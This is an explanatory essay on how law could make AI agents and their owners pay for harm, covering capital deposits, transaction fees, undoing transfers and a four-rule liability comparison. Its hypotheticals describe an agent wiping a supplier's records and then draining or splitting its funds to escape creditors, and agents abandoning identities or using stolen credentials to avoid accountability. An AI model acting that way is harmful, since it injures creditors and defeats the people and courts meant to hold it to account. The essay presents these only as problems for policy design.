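Suppose an agent trades with a $5,000 fund and owes $2,000 to its owner and $6,000 to suppliers. If the owner is paid first, the suppliers share the remaining $3,000. If all creditors share in proportion to their claims, each gets 62.5 percent of what it is owed, so the suppliers get $3,750 and the owner gets $1,250. Proportional sharing looks better for a purchasing agent, because an owner who profits from the agent's trade shouldn't be paid before the suppliers when the trade fails.

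The peculium is an attractive model for an agent's contracts. Suppliers would know what assets back the agent, and its owner would know the most that an unauthorised deal could cost. But the peculium did not limit liability for wrongs such as theft or damage to property. For those, the master had to pay the damages in full or hand over the slave. The supplier's lost records belong in this category, and handing over the agent makes no sense for software because the shop could download another copy the same afternoon.

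### Capital for agents with no owner

Some agents may have no master to sue. Tyler Cowen, an economist, and Pearson call an agent untethered if nobody can trace its actions to a person or organisation that the law can hold responsible. In August 2026 they asked whether such agents should have to hold capital, as banks do, so that bad behaviour costs them something. They present this as a thought experiment rather than a recommendation.

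An agent would register, deposit money and receive a credential. Sellers of computing time would refuse to serve an agent without a credential, and a business that dealt with one anyway might become liable for the harm the agent did. If a registered agent hurt somebody, a court could take its deposit. The threat of losing money deters an agent only if the agent keeps the same identity between the act and the penalty, the agent wants money, and the court can reach that money.

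It is hard to decide how large the deposit should be. An agent with a small deposit, like an A-corp with few assets, has little to lose from causing great harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem. But a very high requirement pushes business elsewhere. Cowen and Pearson give the hypothetical example of an 80 percent capital requirement for American banks, which would push much of their lending to less regulated firms.

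The deposit is more dependable as compensation, because compensating people doesn't require anyone to know what the agent wants. Cowen and Pearson borrow a comparison with ships from the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan. A court can seize and sell a ship to pay the people it has harmed, even if its owner is unknown or bankrupt. They admit that money can't undo some harms, such as an agent publishing a patient's psychiatric records.

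They also point out that an agent might escape by abandoning its registered identity after doing damage, or by spreading its activities over many identities so that each has little to lose. Unless somebody lends it the deposit, an agent must have earned the money before it registered, so it could already survive outside the system.

Broughel argues that nobody can require anything of an agent that has no one behind it, so in practice the requirement applies to the companies the agent deals with. An agent with its own hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency can avoid many of those companies, so the proposal is least likely to reach the agents that are hardest to trace.

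Broughel doesn't think this is fatal. Banks have to identify their customers, and we keep that rule even though some criminals get through with false papers. Broughel also suggests a small fee on each transaction, which computing and payment companies would collect. At a penny per email, an ordinary user would owe little, but a spammer who sent ten million messages would owe $100,000. Such a fee would work well against agents that do harm through volume, but it wouldn't have helped the supplier, whose records could disappear with one command.

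### Undoing a transfer

Creditors can collect from a reachable fund only if it still has money in it. American states let creditors reverse some transfers that a debtor makes to avoid paying them, usually under a version of the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act. The Colorado Bar Association notes that the code leaves such transfers to those laws, and New Hampshire's old statute expressly provided that a spendthrift clause did not override them.

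Creditors can seek to undo a transfer on either of two grounds. They can prove that the debtor meant to cheat them, often from signs such as secrecy or a transfer to a relative. Or they can show that the debtor transferred something for much less than it was worth while insolvent, or became insolvent as a result. The second ground is more useful when an AI agent made the transfer, because the court doesn't have to decide what a program intended.

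Suppose an agent belongs to a company whose only asset is $5,000. The agent wipes some records, and the company now owes a supplier $40,000. An hour later, the agent sends $4,000 to another company with the same owner and gets nothing in return, which leaves the first company with $1,000. The supplier can recover the $4,000 from the second company, even though it had not yet sued when the money moved. But if the agent instead spends the $4,000 on computing time at the market price, an honest seller can keep the payment. The supplier can then claim only the unused computing time, and there may be none.

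Creditors usually have about four years to act under these laws, so it makes no legal difference whether the money moved in a second or a month. But following the money can be too expensive. If tracing each transfer costs the supplier $500 in legal fees, tracing eight would use up the whole $4,000, and an agent could make eight transfers in a few seconds. It could also split the money into forty payments of $100, none of which would be worth tracing even one step.

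A public registry linking every account to an owner, like the one proposed for A-corps, would make tracing much cheaper. Cryptocurrency transactions may be recorded publicly, but the records don't necessarily identify who holds each account. Cowen and Pearson expect hidden money to resurface eventually, because agents need computing power, hardware and energy, which humans sell for ordinary money. That could help the police with a large theft but is unlikely to help a supplier owed $4,000.

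Stopping the money from leaving is much cheaper than recovering it later. An enforcement point could block any gift from the agent's budget and hold unusually large payments for a day, to give the supplier time to ask for a freeze. This is the best reason for combining a restraint on the agent's own transfers with a fund that victims can reach. The freeze would need a safeguard, such as a deposit from whoever requests it. Otherwise, a competitor could shut down the shop's ordering with a false claim.

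### The $40,000 loss under four rules

Suppose the shop's owner has $60,000 of her own and the agent hasn't spent any of its $5,000 budget. Assume also that the supplier has a good legal claim, which may require proof that somebody was careless. There are four possible rules:

- Under a spendthrift shield, the supplier can claim only against the budget, and the clause protects it.
- Under a reachable fund, the supplier can take the budget but nothing else.
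- Under limited liability, a company runs the agent, and the supplier can take everything the company owns. Say this is $20,000, including the budget.
- Under full liability, the owner must pay for all the damage herself.

The rule also affects how careful she is. Suppose she could pay $300 a year for a second program that checks every deletion and cuts the yearly chance of this accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The check would prevent an average loss of 0.01 × $40,000 = $400 a year, so it is worth buying. But she weighs the $300 only against the part of the loss that she or her company would pay.

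| Rule | Owner or her company pays | Supplier bears | Yearly saving to the owner from the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spendthrift shield | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Reachable fund | $5,000 | $35,000 | $50 |
| Limited liability | $20,000 | $20,000 | $200 |
| Full liability | $40,000 | $0 | $400 |

If she cares only about money, she will buy the check only if she is fully liable. Letting the supplier collect from the fund is fairer to the supplier than shielding the fund, but it gives her almost as little reason to be careful.

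Full liability has limits too. If the owner had only $10,000, including the budget, the supplier would still bear $30,000 of the loss and the owner would lose everything she had. Some people would stop using agents rather than take that risk, including people whose agents do more good than harm.

She could instead be required to keep $40,000 in the fund. That would protect the supplier, but it would tie up another $35,000, which at 5 percent interest would cost her $1,750 a year. Insuring the $35,000 above her budget would be cheaper, at an average of $700 a year without the check and $350 with it, before the insurer's expenses. If the insurer lowers the premium to match, the check saves her $350 a year in premiums and an average of $50 in losses from her own fund. The total is $400, the same as under full liability, so she buys the check.

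This works only if the insurer can tell whether she runs the check and her accident record stays with her. A shopkeeper with a name and an address can't abandon her identity as easily as an agent with no known owner might, so compulsory insurance looks more practical for agents whose owners are known.
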